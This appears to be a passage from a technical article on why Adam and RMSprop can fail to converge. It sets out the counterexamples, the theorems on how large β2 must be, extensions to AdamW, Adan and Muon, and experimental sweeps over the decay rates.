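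Taniguchi, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *ADOPT*, found the same dependence between gₜ and its divisor behind RMSprop's behaviour on smooth non-convex problems. To prove that a step goes downhill on average, they separate the two by replacing the current squared gradient inside v with its expected value. This replacement adds a term to their bound on the gradient. Even with the step size matched to the length of the run, more steps don't reduce that term, though it goes to zero as β2 approaches 1. An upper bound can't show that the error occurs, but the counterexamples show that some error of this kind is unavoidable.

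### From a majority vote to SGD

When β1 = β2 = 0, only the sign of each gradient matters, so the direction x moves over many steps depends on whether more gradients are positive or negative. With 99 gradients of −1 and one of +1,000, the average gradient is about +9, so x should move left. RMSprop instead moves it 98 step sizes to the right, and would do the same if the large gradient were +1,000,000.

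As β2 approaches 1, the divisor becomes nearly constant and the update direction approaches that of SGD. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) describes the same change for Adam on random minibatches. Adam's expected update is close to the gradient direction when β2 is large, because v changes slowly and is predictable, but it starts to turn the opposite way when β2 is small.

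Between these extremes, the three-step problem allows an exact account of how fast the distortion fades. Take β1 = 0 and ε = 0, write h for 1 − β2, and suppose that h is small. A small distortion can only reverse the drift if the three gradients almost cancel, so let C be close to 2. For d = 3, the formula of Zhou and colleagues becomes

v = 1 + (C² − 1)·β2ⁱ⁻¹/(1 + β2 + β2²)

at position i. Here C² − 1 is about 3, and 1 + β2 + β2² is about 3(1 − h). To first order in h, the three values of v are:

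- 2 + h after the large gradient
- 2 after the first small gradient
- 2 − h after the second small gradient

Their inverse square roots are 1/√2 times 1 − h/4, 1 and 1 + h/4. Multiplying each by its gradient and adding up gives

drift ≈ (1/√2)·[−C·(1 − h/4) + 1 + (1 + h/4)] = (1/√2)·[−(C − 2) + (C + 1)·h/4]

With C close to 2, the last term is ¾h. The drift is therefore in the wrong direction when

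C − 2 < ¾(1 − β2), approximately.

At β2 = 0.95 the approximate limit on C − 2 is 0.0375, while the exact formulas for v give 0.040. At β2 = 0.999 the limit is 0.00075, so RMSprop fails only if the large gradient exceeds the two small ones combined by less than one part in 2,600. Even when it fails, its average regret of 2(C − 2)/3 is small, at most about ½(1 − β2).

The distortion shrinks in proportion to 1 − β2 for other cycles as well, but the constant depends heavily on how rare the large gradient is. The same expansion for a cycle of length d shows that the drift is wrong when

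C − (d − 1) < (1 − β2)·(C² − 1)(C + 1)(d − 1) / (4(C² + d − 1))

For C = d = 10, this gives a threshold of β2 ≈ 0.9555, compared with 0.9554 from the full calculation. For C = d = 100, the window must be about 2,500 steps, or 25 times the gap. In this family of problems, where the gradients always add up to +1 per cycle, the required window grows roughly as d²/4.

### Where the two explanations part

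Both explanations depend on 1 − β2, the weight of the newest gradient in v. This weight determines how much a gradient enlarges its own divisor, and it is also the fraction of the old v that disappears at each step. In an exponential moving average, lengthening the memory therefore always weakens the correlation between a gradient and its divisor, so we can't determine which explanation is right by raising β2.

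The order of the gradients affects the strength of the bias. Suppose that RMSprop draws the three losses of the three-step problem at random, with equal probability, instead of in a fixed cycle. The old value of v then carries no information about which gradient comes next, so its decay lengthens the steps for large and small gradients alike. The remaining bias comes only from the current gradient's own contribution to v. With h = 1 − β2, v averages, to first order, 2 + 2h when the large gradient arrives and 2 − h when a small one does. RMSprop then drifts in the wrong direction when C − 2 is below 1.5h, which is twice the limit for the fixed cycle.

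So regular spacing halves the damage in this example. In the fixed cycle, v is lowest just before the large gradient arrives, which offsets half of that gradient's effect on its own divisor. The decay of v therefore lengthens the step taken on the large gradient, though it also lengthens the last of the opposing steps.

Delaying v by one or more steps can test the forgetting and correlation explanations, which give different predictions when the divisor rises and falls but leaves out the current gradient. Γ would still be negative much of the time, so the forgetting explanation doesn't guarantee convergence. Under the correlation explanation, the method should work on random draws, because the expected step is the average gradient multiplied by a positive number. The prediction is less clear on a fixed cycle, because the gradients are not independent. For instance, if the delay is exactly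 one cycle, the settled steps are the same as with no delay.

The two explanations also differ when the divisor never falls but includes the current gradient, as in AdaGrad. Γ is then never negative, so by the argument from Γ there is no problem. The correlation is still present, and on random draws it can push x the wrong way early in a run if the average gradient is small. But the newest gradient's share of AdaGrad's sum shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the bias shrinks with it, whereas in RMSprop that share stays at 1 − β2. This suggests that the correlation does lasting harm only when v depends on a limited number of recent gradients. To that extent, Reddi and colleagues are right to blame the short memory.

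The explanations lead to different remedies. Reddi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm needs a long-term memory of past gradients, while Zhou and colleagues would keep the memory short and remove the current gradient from v. Akrout and Tweed point out that a long memory has a drawback in deep learning. Gradients there vary with minibatch noise, but they also change as the parameters move into regions where the loss has a different shape. Squared gradients from a region the parameters have left are out of date, and a short memory lets Adam discard them. The three-step problem shows the harm in forgetting but not this benefit, because its slopes are the same everywhere.

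## Counterexamples for every setting of the decay rates

Theorem 2 of Reddi and colleagues shows that for any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. RMSprop solves the three-step problem with C = 3 once β2 is above about 0.47, but no fixed β2 that meets the theorem's condition works for every convex problem, with or without momentum. Almost all settings that people use meet the condition, since √0.999 is 0.9995 and √0.95 is about 0.975, both above the usual β1 of 0.9.

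### A longer cycle for a longer memory

The problem again has one parameter between −1 and 1. The slope is C once every C steps and −1 on the other C − 1 steps, so the slopes in a cycle add up to +1 and the best fixed point is x = −1. The single number C sets both the size of the large gradient and its rarity. Whoever builds the problem picks C after seeing β1 and β2, and makes it large enough for three things to happen:

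- Momentum turns negative before the cycle ends, so none of the large gradient's push carries over into the next cycle.
- v has forgotten most of the large gradient by the middle of the cycle. The proof requires β2^((C−2)/2)·C² ≤ 1, which keeps v at or below 2 for the second half.
- The steps to the right in that second half outweigh everything the large gradient can do.

The last requirement is easy to meet because the total movement to the left has an upper bound that doesn't depend on C. As in the three-step problem, √v grows with the large gradient and cancels its size. Momentum carries part of that gradient into later steps, while √v also decays. At each step, the remaining part divided by √v is multiplied by at most β1/√β2, so the proof needs β1 < √β2 to keep the sum of these terms finite. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the bound is about 32 step sizes. The movement to the right grows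 with C and exceeds this bound when C is large enough.

Each cycle therefore increases x by at least a fixed multiple of 1/√t until x reaches +1. From then on, x ends every cycle at +1, and the regret grows by at least 2 every C steps.

The proof requires a much larger C than Adam needs to fail. With β1 = 0.9, its conditions hold from C = 486 at β2 = 0.95 and from about C = 42,600 at β2 = 0.999. The settled drift, calculated with momentum, already points the wrong way at C = 17 for β2 = 0.95 and at about C = 74 for β2 = 0.999. Zhou and colleagues also found in simulations that the smallest C that makes Adam fail increases as either β1 or β2 increases.

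Kingma and Ba's theorem assumed that β1 decays over time, whereas Theorem 2 holds it fixed. Reddi and colleagues say that their examples extend easily to a decaying β1, because the examples depend on β2 staying bounded away from 1.

### Random gradients

Training data rarely comes in a fixed cycle, so Reddi and colleagues also prove a random version. In their Theorem 3, as in the random example described earlier, the gradient is C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1) and −1 otherwise, so the expected loss is δ·x. They show that for any β1 < √β2, Adam's expected step is to the right if C is large enough.

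Their proof splits the expected step into three parts, here in units of the step size:

- A large gradient arrives with probability of about 1/C. The step taken then moves x left by at most 1/√(1 − β2).
- Momentum left over from earlier steps can push x to the left only if a large gradient came within roughly the last log C/log(1/β1) steps. The chance of that is at most of order (log C)/C, and the size of the push is again limited.
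- Small gradients arrive on almost every step. Since v averages about C, each one contributes a push to the right of about (1 − β1)/√C or more.

As C grows, 1/√C shrinks more slowly than (log C)/C, so the push to the right is the larger one when C is large enough. The bounds are even looser than in the cyclic case. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, they guarantee failure only when C is above about 140 million.

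Theorem 3 is also limited because it concerns only the expected position of x, not where a single run ends. Reddi and colleagues leave out the projection for simplicity and conclude that the expected position never falls below the starting point. If x starts at 0 or above, the expected loss therefore stays at least δ above its minimum.

### The test with slopes 1010 and −10

Reddi and colleagues ran Adam on a problem of this kind with realistic decay rates, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. The slope is 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and x lies between −1 and 1. The slopes add up to +10 per cycle, so x = −1 is best. Adam's x went to +1, and its average regret did not go to zero. AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, went to −1 with the same β1 and β2, and its average regret went to zero.

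We can check how much this depends on β2. Dividing every slope by 10 leaves Adam's steps unchanged, apart from ε, and turns the problem into one with C = 101 and a cycle of 101 steps. The formula of Zhou and colleagues for the settled v then gives the drift per cycle, in units of the step size:

| β2 | Drift without momentum | Drift with β1 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| 0.999 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
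| 0.9999 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Only β2 = 0.9999 gives the drift the right sign. Adam with its default decay rates would therefore also end at +1 on this problem, though much more slowly than with β2 = 0.99. A constant divisor would give a drift of −0.10.

In the random version of the test, the slope is 1010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to +1. The average slope is only +0.2, while a single gradient has a standard deviation of about 101, so it would take roughly 250,000 samples for the average to exceed the noise by one standard error. SGD still gets the direction right in the long run because its errors cancel, whereas Adam's errors are biased in one direction and accumulate.

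### Every β1 and β2, with slopes no larger than 3

Theorem 2 did not cover β1 ≥ √β2, and it needed ever larger gradients as β2 approached 1, so Adam might still have converged if the size of the gradients were limited. Heilman and Mohanty closed both gaps in July 2026 by proving that for every β1 and β2 in [0, 1), and every ε, there is a problem with gradients between 1 and 3 in size on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero.

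Their problem is the three-step cycle with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, on which RMSprop with a large ε also fails. They choose the small positive number δ after β1, β2 and ε are fixed. Huang and colleagues had already used the same idea for RMSprop, with C slightly above 2, but the treatment of momentum is new. The argument is also shorter than the proof of Theorem 2.

**Both averages settle into a cycle.** The second-moment estimate v settles as before, and so does m, because each cycle multiplies its distance from a repeating pattern by β1³. Writing a for the large slope, the settled values of m are

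- after the large gradient, m = (a − β1 − β1²)/(1 + β1 + β1²)
- after the first small gradient, m = (β1·a − 1 − β1²)/(1 + β1 + β1²)
- after the second small gradient, m = (β1²·a − 1 − β1)/(1 + β1 + β1²)

**At a = 2, the drift is strictly in the wrong direction for all β1 and β2.** The three values of m add up to zero, as the gradients do. The value after the large gradient is positive and the other two are negative, so the argument without momentum still applies. The divisor is largest for the one leftward movement, with or without ε, so x drifts to the right.

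For example, at β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, the three movements are −0.0747, +0.0026 and +0.0740 step sizes, so the drift is +0.0019.

The drift depends continuously on the slope a, so it is still positive at a = 2 + δ when δ is small enough, even though x = −1 is now the best point.

**Projection onto the interval does not undo the drift.** Heilman and Mohanty show that it cannot cut off any movement to the right before x reaches +1. The leftward movement comes first in the cycle, and the left end of the interval can only shorten it. The right end shortens a movement only when x has already reached +1. A cycle therefore leaves x either at +1 or at least as far to the right as the total drift would.

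It follows that x ends at +1 from any starting point, and the average regret tends to 2δ/3, as it does without momentum.

Heilman and Mohanty prove the same for random draws, with slope 2 + δ at probability 1/3 and −1 at probability 2/3. At δ = 0, m averages zero. Drawing a large gradient in place of a small one, now or in the past, raises both m and v. So m and 1/√v tend to move in opposite directions, which makes the average of m/√v negative, and the average step points right. Continuity again extends this to small positive δ. A chance run of large gradients can still carry x away from +1, but they show that these excursions shrink to zero with step sizes α/√t. With probability 1, x converges to +1 and the average regret tends to 2δ/3. This conclusion is stronger than Theorem 3's because it describes single runs and includes the projection.

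All these problems restrict x to an interval, but Adam can also fail without that restriction. Heilman and Mohanty sketch an example on the whole line, with a long cycle in which the loss is −x² for two thirds of the steps and 16x² for the rest. The average loss is convex, with its minimum at 0. During each long run of one kind of loss, Adam moves x by about one step size per step, however steep the loss is. So x moves away from 0 for two thirds of the steps and back for only one third, and it grows without bound.

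### How momentum changes the size of the failure

The formulas for m show how small δ has to be. Let h = 1 − β2 be small. As in the case without momentum, the inverse roots of the three settled values of v are 1/√2 times 1 − h/4, 1 and 1 + h/4. The three values of m add up to δ, so

drift ≈ −(1/√2)·[δ − (h/4)·(m after the large gradient − m after the second small one)]

At a = 2, the difference in the last bracket is 3(1 − β1²)/(1 + β1 + β1²). The drift is therefore wrong when

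δ < ¾(1 − β2) · (1 − β1²)/(1 + β1 + β1²), approximately.

Without momentum, the last fraction is 1, which gives the limit of ¾(1 − β2) found earlier for RMSprop. At β1 = 0.9 the fraction is 0.07, so momentum shrinks the range of failing problems by a factor of 14. This happens because an average over about 10 steps covers several whole cycles, so most of the difference between the three gradients cancels before Adam divides by the root of the average squared gradient. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, δ must be below about 0.00005 for Adam to fail.

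Zhou and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the effective learning rate, a large enough β1 makes Adam converge on any given problem with a fixed cycle, because m then approaches the average gradient over a cycle. This doesn't conflict with Heilman and Mohanty's theorem, because they choose δ after β1.

Random draws change the picture, because momentum then gives much less protection. Take linear losses with random slopes g, and suppose that v stays near its average, E[g²]. A gradient's own contribution to v shortens its step by a fraction of about (1 − β2)·(g² − E[g²])/(2E[g²]). Averaging over all gradients, Adam moves in the wrong direction when the mean gradient is positive but smaller than about

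(1 − β2) · E[g³]/(2E[g²]) · (1 − β1)/(1 − β1·β2)

The last fraction is the effect of momentum. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 it equals 0.99, so momentum removes only 1% of the bias. Every gradient that still has noticeable weight in m also has nearly its full weight in v, so it still enlarges the divisor. Momentum noticeably reduces the bias only if m averages over about as many past steps as v does.

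For the three slopes of Heilman and Mohanty, these approximations give the following limits on δ:

| β1 | β2 | Limit on δ, fixed cycle | Limit on δ, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0026 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 |

At the default settings, the random problem allows a δ almost 30 times as large as the cyclic one does. Training on shuffled minibatches is more like the random problem, so the cyclic figures overstate how much momentum protects against non-convergence.

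An experiment by Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this. They drew gradients at random with C = 101 and a mean of 0.02, and ran Adam with β2 = 0.999. x moved the wrong way both without momentum and with β1 = 0.9. By the formula, the bias is about 0.05 in both cases, more than twice the mean gradient. x moved the right way only with much stronger momentum. By the formula, β1 would have to be above roughly 0.999, which means averaging gradients over more than 1,000 steps.

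### Other optimisers, including one without squared gradients

Heilman and Mohanty extend their theorem to five other optimisers. For each one, they show that the drift is wrong when the slopes cancel, then use continuity.

The counterexample for AdamW moves the interval to run from −4 to −2. Weight decay pulls x towards zero, which is now to the right, so it adds to the drift in the wrong direction. On the original interval, it would oppose the drift once x was positive. With β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1, the two would balance at about x = 0.006, so x would stop near the middle instead of at the worst end. The theorem is correct as stated, but weight decay can limit how far x moves in the wrong direction when it opposes the drift.

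NAdam gives the newest gradient extra weight in the numerator, which leaves the signs of the three movements unchanged. AdaMax replaces v with a decaying maximum of the gradients' absolute values, which is also highest when the large gradient arrives. Adan adds an average of the differences between successive gradients. Its divisor can be largest one step after the large gradient, following the first small one, so the proof for Adan needs a separate calculation for this case.

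Muon also fails, even though it keeps no average of squared gradients. When the momentum matrix has a single entry, Muon's rescaling keeps only that entry's sign. In the three-step problem with a near 2, the momentum settles into a cycle where it is positive for one step and negative for two, so Muon moves x by −1, +1 and +1 step sizes. The net drift is one step size per cycle, compared with 0.0019 for Adam at β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95. This happens when δ is below (1 − β1)²/β1, which is 0.011 at β1 = 0.9. For larger δ, the momentum is still positive after the first small gradient, and Muon moves in the right direction.

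Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, show that this reduction to signs is not special to a single entry. Whenever the loss depends only on the diagonal of a matrix, Muon moves each diagonal entry according to the sign of its momentum. They use this to build a counterexample with one fixed loss, so there are no alternating minibatches. Call the first two diagonal entries x and y. The loss is

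f = c·|x + y| + |x − y|, with c between 0 and 1

and its minimum is zero, reached when both entries are zero. Away from the creases where x = y or x = −y, the slopes in x and y have opposite signs, because the second term is steeper than the first. Without momentum, Muon then changes x and y by equal and opposite amounts, so x + y never changes. If the sum starts at 2, the loss can never fall below 2c, however small the steps become.

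With momentum β1 and c = (1 − β1)/2, Parshakova and colleagues prove that the loss stays at least 1 − β1 above its minimum from some starting points. If the step sizes shrink to zero, their proof needs a carefully chosen starting point. For β1 below 0.5, they choose a smaller c and show that Muon fails to converge to a minimiser from almost every starting point. The creases are essential, since Muon without momentum converges on smooth functions when the step sizes suit the problem.

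An optimiser can therefore lose the relative size of its gradients either by using an exponential average of their squares or by taking their signs. Removing the average alone does not restore convergence.

### How much Adam loses

A positive average regret can be very small. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the cyclic problem of Heilman and Mohanty gives an average regret below 0.00004, while the average gradient has size 4/3. Random draws raise the limit to about 0.001. Adam still chooses the worst point on these problems, but that point is only slightly worse than the best one.

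The approximation for random draws gives a more general bound. If no gradient is larger than G, then E[g³] is at most G·E[g²], so the bias is at most (1 − β2)·G/2. Adam can go the wrong way only when the mean gradient is smaller than this, and its average regret on an interval of length 2 is then below (1 − β2)·G. At β2 = 0.999, that is a thousandth of the largest gradient, which is small compared with a typical gradient unless the largest is thousands of times larger than the rest.

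In the earlier problem, the gradient is 5,000 once every 4,000 steps and −1 otherwise. RMSprop with β2 = 0.999 drifts to the wrong end, with an average regret of about 0.5, and adding momentum of 0.9 hardly changes this. The regret is larger if the large gradient is 100,000 and comes once every 20,000 steps. In each cycle, Adam at the default decay rates then moves about 32 step sizes to the left because of the large gradient and almost 5,300 to the right because of the small ones. The average regret is about 8, or eight times the size of a typical gradient. A failure of this size requires rare gradients that account for most of the total slope, with gaps between them much longer than the memory of v.

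Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are carefully constructed, but they think the same effect could realistically at least slow training. They conclude that avoiding the failure requires fitting β1, β2 and ε to the problem. They add that a model with many parameters might need separate settings for each one, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. Zhang and colleagues reply that practitioners do choose the decay rates once they know the problem, and that one suitable pair can work for all the parameters.

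## How large β2 must be once the problem is fixed

In practice, people choose the decay rates after they have a problem. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that when the problem is fixed first, Adam converges, in a limited sense, if β2 is large enough for that problem. Zhang and colleagues extended and shortened the proof in 2026.

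### The order of the two choices

Without their side conditions, the two results are:

- Reddi and colleagues: for every β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, there exists a problem on which Adam fails.
- Zhang and colleagues: for every class of problems, there exists a threshold below 1 such that Adam converges on every problem in the class if β2 is above the threshold and β1 < √β2.

Both theorems can be true because the problem that makes RMSprop fail depends on the decay rates, and the decay rates that work depend on the problem. For example, on the problem with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, RMSprop moves the wrong way when δ is below about ¾(1 − β2). If β2 is fixed at 0.999, this limit is 0.00075, so RMSprop fails on the problem with δ = 0.0005. On that same problem, raising β2 to 0.9995 lowers the limit to 0.000375, and RMSprop succeeds.

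Zhang and colleagues compare this with the step size in gradient descent. On the loss L·x²/2, gradient descent with a constant step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηL at every step. Any fixed η makes x grow without bound if the loss is steep enough, but for a given L, any η below 2/L converges. The comparison is logically sound, but the two cases differ in practice. A step size that shrinks as α/√t eventually falls below 2/L for every L, so gradient descent can converge on this loss even when L is unknown, whereas shrinking Adam's step size does not correct for a β2 that is too small.

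### The class of problems

The convergence theorem concerns a training set divided into n minibatches. The full objective f is the average of the minibatch losses f₁ to fₙ. It has three conditions:

- f has a lower bound.
- Moving the parameters by some distance changes each minibatch gradient by at most L times that distance.
- At every point x, the minibatch gradients satisfy Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ D1·‖∇f(x)‖² + D0.

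Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and the values of n, L, D1 and D0 determine the class. The losses need not be convex, the parameters can take any value, and the gradients can be arbitrarily large.

The third condition allows minibatch gradients to differ more from the full gradient as the full gradient grows. Suppose two minibatches have losses x² and 3x². Their gradients are 2x and 6x, and the full gradient is 4x. The squares of the minibatch gradients add up to 40x², which is 2.5 times the square of the full gradient, so the condition holds with D1 = 2.5 and D0 = 0. Many convergence proofs instead assume bounded variance, which puts a fixed limit on the average squared difference between the minibatch gradients and the full gradient. Here that average is 4x², which has no upper limit, so even this simple problem violates bounded variance.

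If D0 = 0, every minibatch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is zero. This is plausible for a model with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. If D0 is positive, the minibatch gradients can still point in opposite directions at the minimum.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Adam draws its minibatches at random with replacement, uses step sizes proportional to 1/√t, and satisfies β1 < √β2 and

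β2 ≥ 1 − O((1 − β1ⁿ)/n⁵)

where O hides a constant factor. If D0 = 0, the smallest expected gradient norm over the first T steps is then at most of order log T/√T, which goes to zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is comparable to the known rate for SGD under the same condition. They prove a similar theorem for random shuffling, the more common practice, in which Adam goes through all n minibatches in a new order each time. The power of n then rises to 5.5.

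The condition β1 < √β2 limits momentum here just as it does in Reddi and colleagues' proof that Adam can fail to converge.

For positive D0, Adam is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the stationary points. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, Zhang's thesis, shows how the bound depends on β2. Up to constants, the bound is

log T/((1 − β2)·√T) + (1 − β2)·√D0

and it applies to the smaller of ‖∇f‖²/√D0 and ‖∇f‖/(2√(d·D1)), where d is the number of parameters. For small gradients, the squared expression is the smaller one. In the long run, the bound on ‖∇f‖² is therefore proportional to (1 − β2)·D0, and the bound on the gradient norm itself to √((1 − β2)·D0).

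By the thesis's formula, raising β2 from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the long-run bound on the gradient norm tenfold. It also multiplies the bound's first term by 100, so that term takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps to shrink to the same level. Adam itself may slow down less than the bound suggests.

The error term that Taniguchi and colleagues found for RMSprop also depends on the number of parameters, the smoothness of the loss and a bound on the gradients, so they too conclude that the right β2 depends on the problem.

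The neighbourhood is more than a weakness of the proofs. Zhang and colleagues ran Adam on an example from Shi and colleagues with ten minibatches:

- one with the loss (x − a)²
- nine with the loss −0.1·(x − 10a/9)²

The average loss is a convex parabola with its minimum at x = 0. At that point, one minibatch has the gradient −2a and the other nine each have 2a/9, so the ten gradients sum to zero. Adam did not reach a zero gradient even with shrinking step sizes, but it came closer when β2 was higher.

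This happens in the example because one large gradient opposes nine small ones, the pattern that biases Adam's steps at the minimum however small they are. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the effective learning rate might not shrink along with the step size. That can't be the reason here, because the average squared gradient near the minimum is 4a²/9, which keeps v well above zero and lets the effective learning rate shrink.

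### Why a large β2 is enough

The proof has to show that Adam's expected step points roughly down the slope of the full objective. The step would do so if v were constant, so Zhang and colleagues bound how much v can change when a new gradient arrives.

When the window of v is much longer than n steps, every minibatch has probably appeared in it about as often as it should, so the largest minibatch gradient has contributed its share to v. One can show that, for any one parameter, the square of this largest gradient is very likely at most about 8n times the expected value of v, as long as that gradient is not too small. The newest gradient enters v with weight 1 − β2, so it can shift v from its expected value by a fraction of at most about 16n(1 − β2). With n = 1,000 and 1 − β2 = 10⁻⁷, that fraction is 0.16%, so dividing by √v is almost the same as dividing by a constant.

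The probability that some minibatch is badly under-represented is at most

n(n + 1)·exp(−1/(160n(1 − β2)))

For n = 1,000, this bound is negligible at 1 − β2 = 10⁻⁷. It exceeds 1, and so gives no information, at 10⁻⁶.

Momentum needs a separate argument because m contains gradients from earlier points. The proof follows a shifted position

zₜ = (xₜ − β1ⁿ·xₜ₋ₙ)/(1 − β1ⁿ)

instead of xₜ. The subtraction almost cancels the influence of gradients more than about n steps old. This is where the factor 1 − β1ⁿ in the threshold comes from. A simpler shift over a single step would give 1 − β1 instead, which at β1 = 0.9 and n = 1,000 would make the allowed 1 − β2 ten times smaller.

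### The threshold is far from the values in use

Ignoring constants, the theorem requires β2 to be at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ for n = 1,000 minibatches, which corresponds to an averaging window of 10¹⁵ steps. That β2 rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. β2 = 0.999 satisfies the condition only if the training set has at most three minibatches.

Zhang and colleagues gave a more flexible threshold in 2022:

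β2 ≥ 1 − O((1 − β1ⁿ)/(n²·ρ))

The number ρ depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the minibatches during the run, and is at most of order n^2.5. In measurements on two image-classification datasets with minibatches of 64 examples, MNIST (n = 937) and CIFAR-10 (n = 781), ρ was roughly n, which relaxes the threshold to 1 − O(n⁻³). However, ρ depends on the path the parameters take, so nobody can know it before the run.

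One component of ρ is a parameter's largest squared minibatch gradient divided by its average squared minibatch gradient. This ratio indicates how closely real gradients resemble the counterexample, and it stayed below 400 in these measurements. If one minibatch had slope n and the others −1, the ratio would be about 936 for n = 937. The measured gradients were less concentrated, but the largest could still be many times a typical one.

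In the counterexample with slopes n and −1 drawn at random, Adam moves in the right direction only when 1 − β2 is below about 2/n², by the estimate in the previous section. The table compares this estimate with the proved thresholds and common settings for n = 1,000, leaving out unknown constants.

| Setting or condition | 1 − β2 | Window, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, β2 = 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 |
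| Adam's default, β2 = 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Needed for slopes n and −1, random draws | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| 2022 theorem with ρ = n | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 2026 theorem, random draws | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2026 theorem, random shuffling | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

The hidden constants make the theorem's requirement even stricter. The proof's condition on β2 tightens as D1 and the number of parameters grow. For slopes n and −1, D1 is n⁴ + n³ − n², or about 10¹² at n = 1,000.

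Zhang and colleagues call their threshold a sufficient condition and do not claim that the powers of n are tight. They also report that the log T/√T term has a constant of order d⁴·n^4.5. Even with a single parameter, this factor is about 3 × 10¹³ at n = 1,000. √T exceeds that only after 10²⁷ steps, whereas a run that uses each minibatch once ends after 1,000.

The theorem therefore shows that for any problem in the class, some fixed β2 below 1 works. It doesn't explain why 0.999 or 0.95 works on a particular network. An explanation would have to use some property of that network's gradients, such as how evenly they are spread over the minibatches.

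### What happens when β2 is small

Zhang and colleagues also prove that Adam can diverge within a class fixed in advance. They adapt the earlier counterexample so that it needs no interval. In its basic form, the minibatch losses have these slopes:

| Region | One minibatch | The other n − 1 minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ −1 | n | −1 |
| x < −1 | n(x + 2) | −(x + 2) |

The average loss is convex, with its minimum at x = −2, where every minibatch gradient is zero. To the right of −1, Adam receives the same gradients as on the long-cycle problem of Reddi and colleagues. Here x has no upper bound, so it drifts to infinity and the loss rises without limit. If x starts on the curved side, the gradients can also grow without limit.

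The proof gives three conditions for divergence. The steps on the small gradients must outweigh the large gradient's total contribution, β1 must be small enough for momentum to be negative at the end of a cycle, and the initial step size must be small enough to keep x on the straight part. The region of β1 and β2 that meets the first two conditions expands as n grows and, according to the theorem, eventually fills the whole square from 0 to 1.

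Adam diverges on this function at small β2 but converges at large β2, because the function also belongs to a class that the convergence theorem covers. Zhang and colleagues call this change a phase transition. For n = 20 and random draws, the estimate used in the table places it at about β2 = 0.995, whereas the convergence theorem, ignoring constants, requires 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Heilman and Mohanty raise several objections to the example and its proof. The published formula multiplies the small slopes by a scale factor a. The loss functions jump at x = −1 unless a = 1, and the written proof covers only a = 1, with a step size that stays constant during each pass through the data. The theorem is meant to cover every class with D1 of at least 2n², which is 800 for n = 20, but with a = 1 the function belongs only to classes with D1 of at least 167,600. Zhang and colleagues reach the 2n² bound by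 setting a = 1/(n − 1)² and state that the same argument applies.

The more important objection is that the first condition requires β1 < √(1 − β2), because its left side is never more than n − 1 and its right side is at least β1·n/√(1 − β2). At β1 = 0.9, the condition can hold only if β2 is below 0.19, however large n is. The region where the proof works therefore does not grow with n to fill the whole square of β1 and β2 values, and it never includes the usual settings. The 2022 paper's corollary that Adam can diverge to infinity for every β1 and β2 relies on the same conditions.

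The restriction comes from a loose estimate, so Adam may still diverge outside the proved region. The proof divides the momentum left by the large gradient by √(1 − β2), the smallest possible value of √v, but v is largest just after that gradient. For the same gradients, with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, the drift calculation gives a drift away from the optimum from n = 17 onwards, even though these values do not satisfy the condition.

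Heilman and Mohanty think the problems with the formula can be fixed, and suggest their own whole-line example as a replacement that should give the intended result.

The shape of the boundary between divergence and convergence is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues conclude that at least one boundary exists but have not determined how many there are. This weakens the 2022 paper's advice that if Adam converges at one pair of decay rates, it will also converge at the same β1 with any larger β2. The experiments support this, but the theorem guarantees it only above a very high threshold. The 2026 version gives more modest advice, which is to raise β2 first if Adam works badly, especially with small batches, and then to try values of β1 below √β2.

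### The sweep over 2,500 settings

To see whether real networks show the same pattern, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every combination of β1 and β2 from 0 to 0.98 in steps of 0.02. That gives 50 values of each, or 2,500 pairs. The two set-ups were:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | one hidden layer of 16 units | ResNet-18 |
| Minibatch size | 1 | 16 |
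| Step size | 0.0001 | 0.001, cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90 |

When β2 was large, the training loss was low for almost every β1. When β1 and β2 were both small, it was about 1.4 times as high. In the same sweep on a convex counterexample with n = 10, the error was 70 times as high in the bad region. Transformer-XL, a language model, also did worse at small β2 when trained on Wikipedia articles.

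These results support the general advice to use a large β2, but they don't test the theorem's threshold. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so n = 60,000 with one image per minibatch, and the threshold is about 1 − 10⁻²⁴. Every pair in the grid has a β2 far below that, including all the pairs that worked well. The grid also doesn't reach the default β2 of 0.999.

A loss 1.4 times as high after a fixed number of epochs is also much milder than divergence. The higher loss could come from Adam's bias, from slower progress, or from a step size that suits large β2 better, since each task used one step-size schedule for the whole grid. Separating these causes would require tuning the step size for each pair and training for longer.

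Another MNIST test varied the minibatch size at β1 = 0.9. Smaller minibatches needed a larger β2 to reach a low loss. The theory predicts this because smaller minibatches mean a larger n. Averaging over more examples also makes it less likely that one minibatch has a gradient far larger than the rest.

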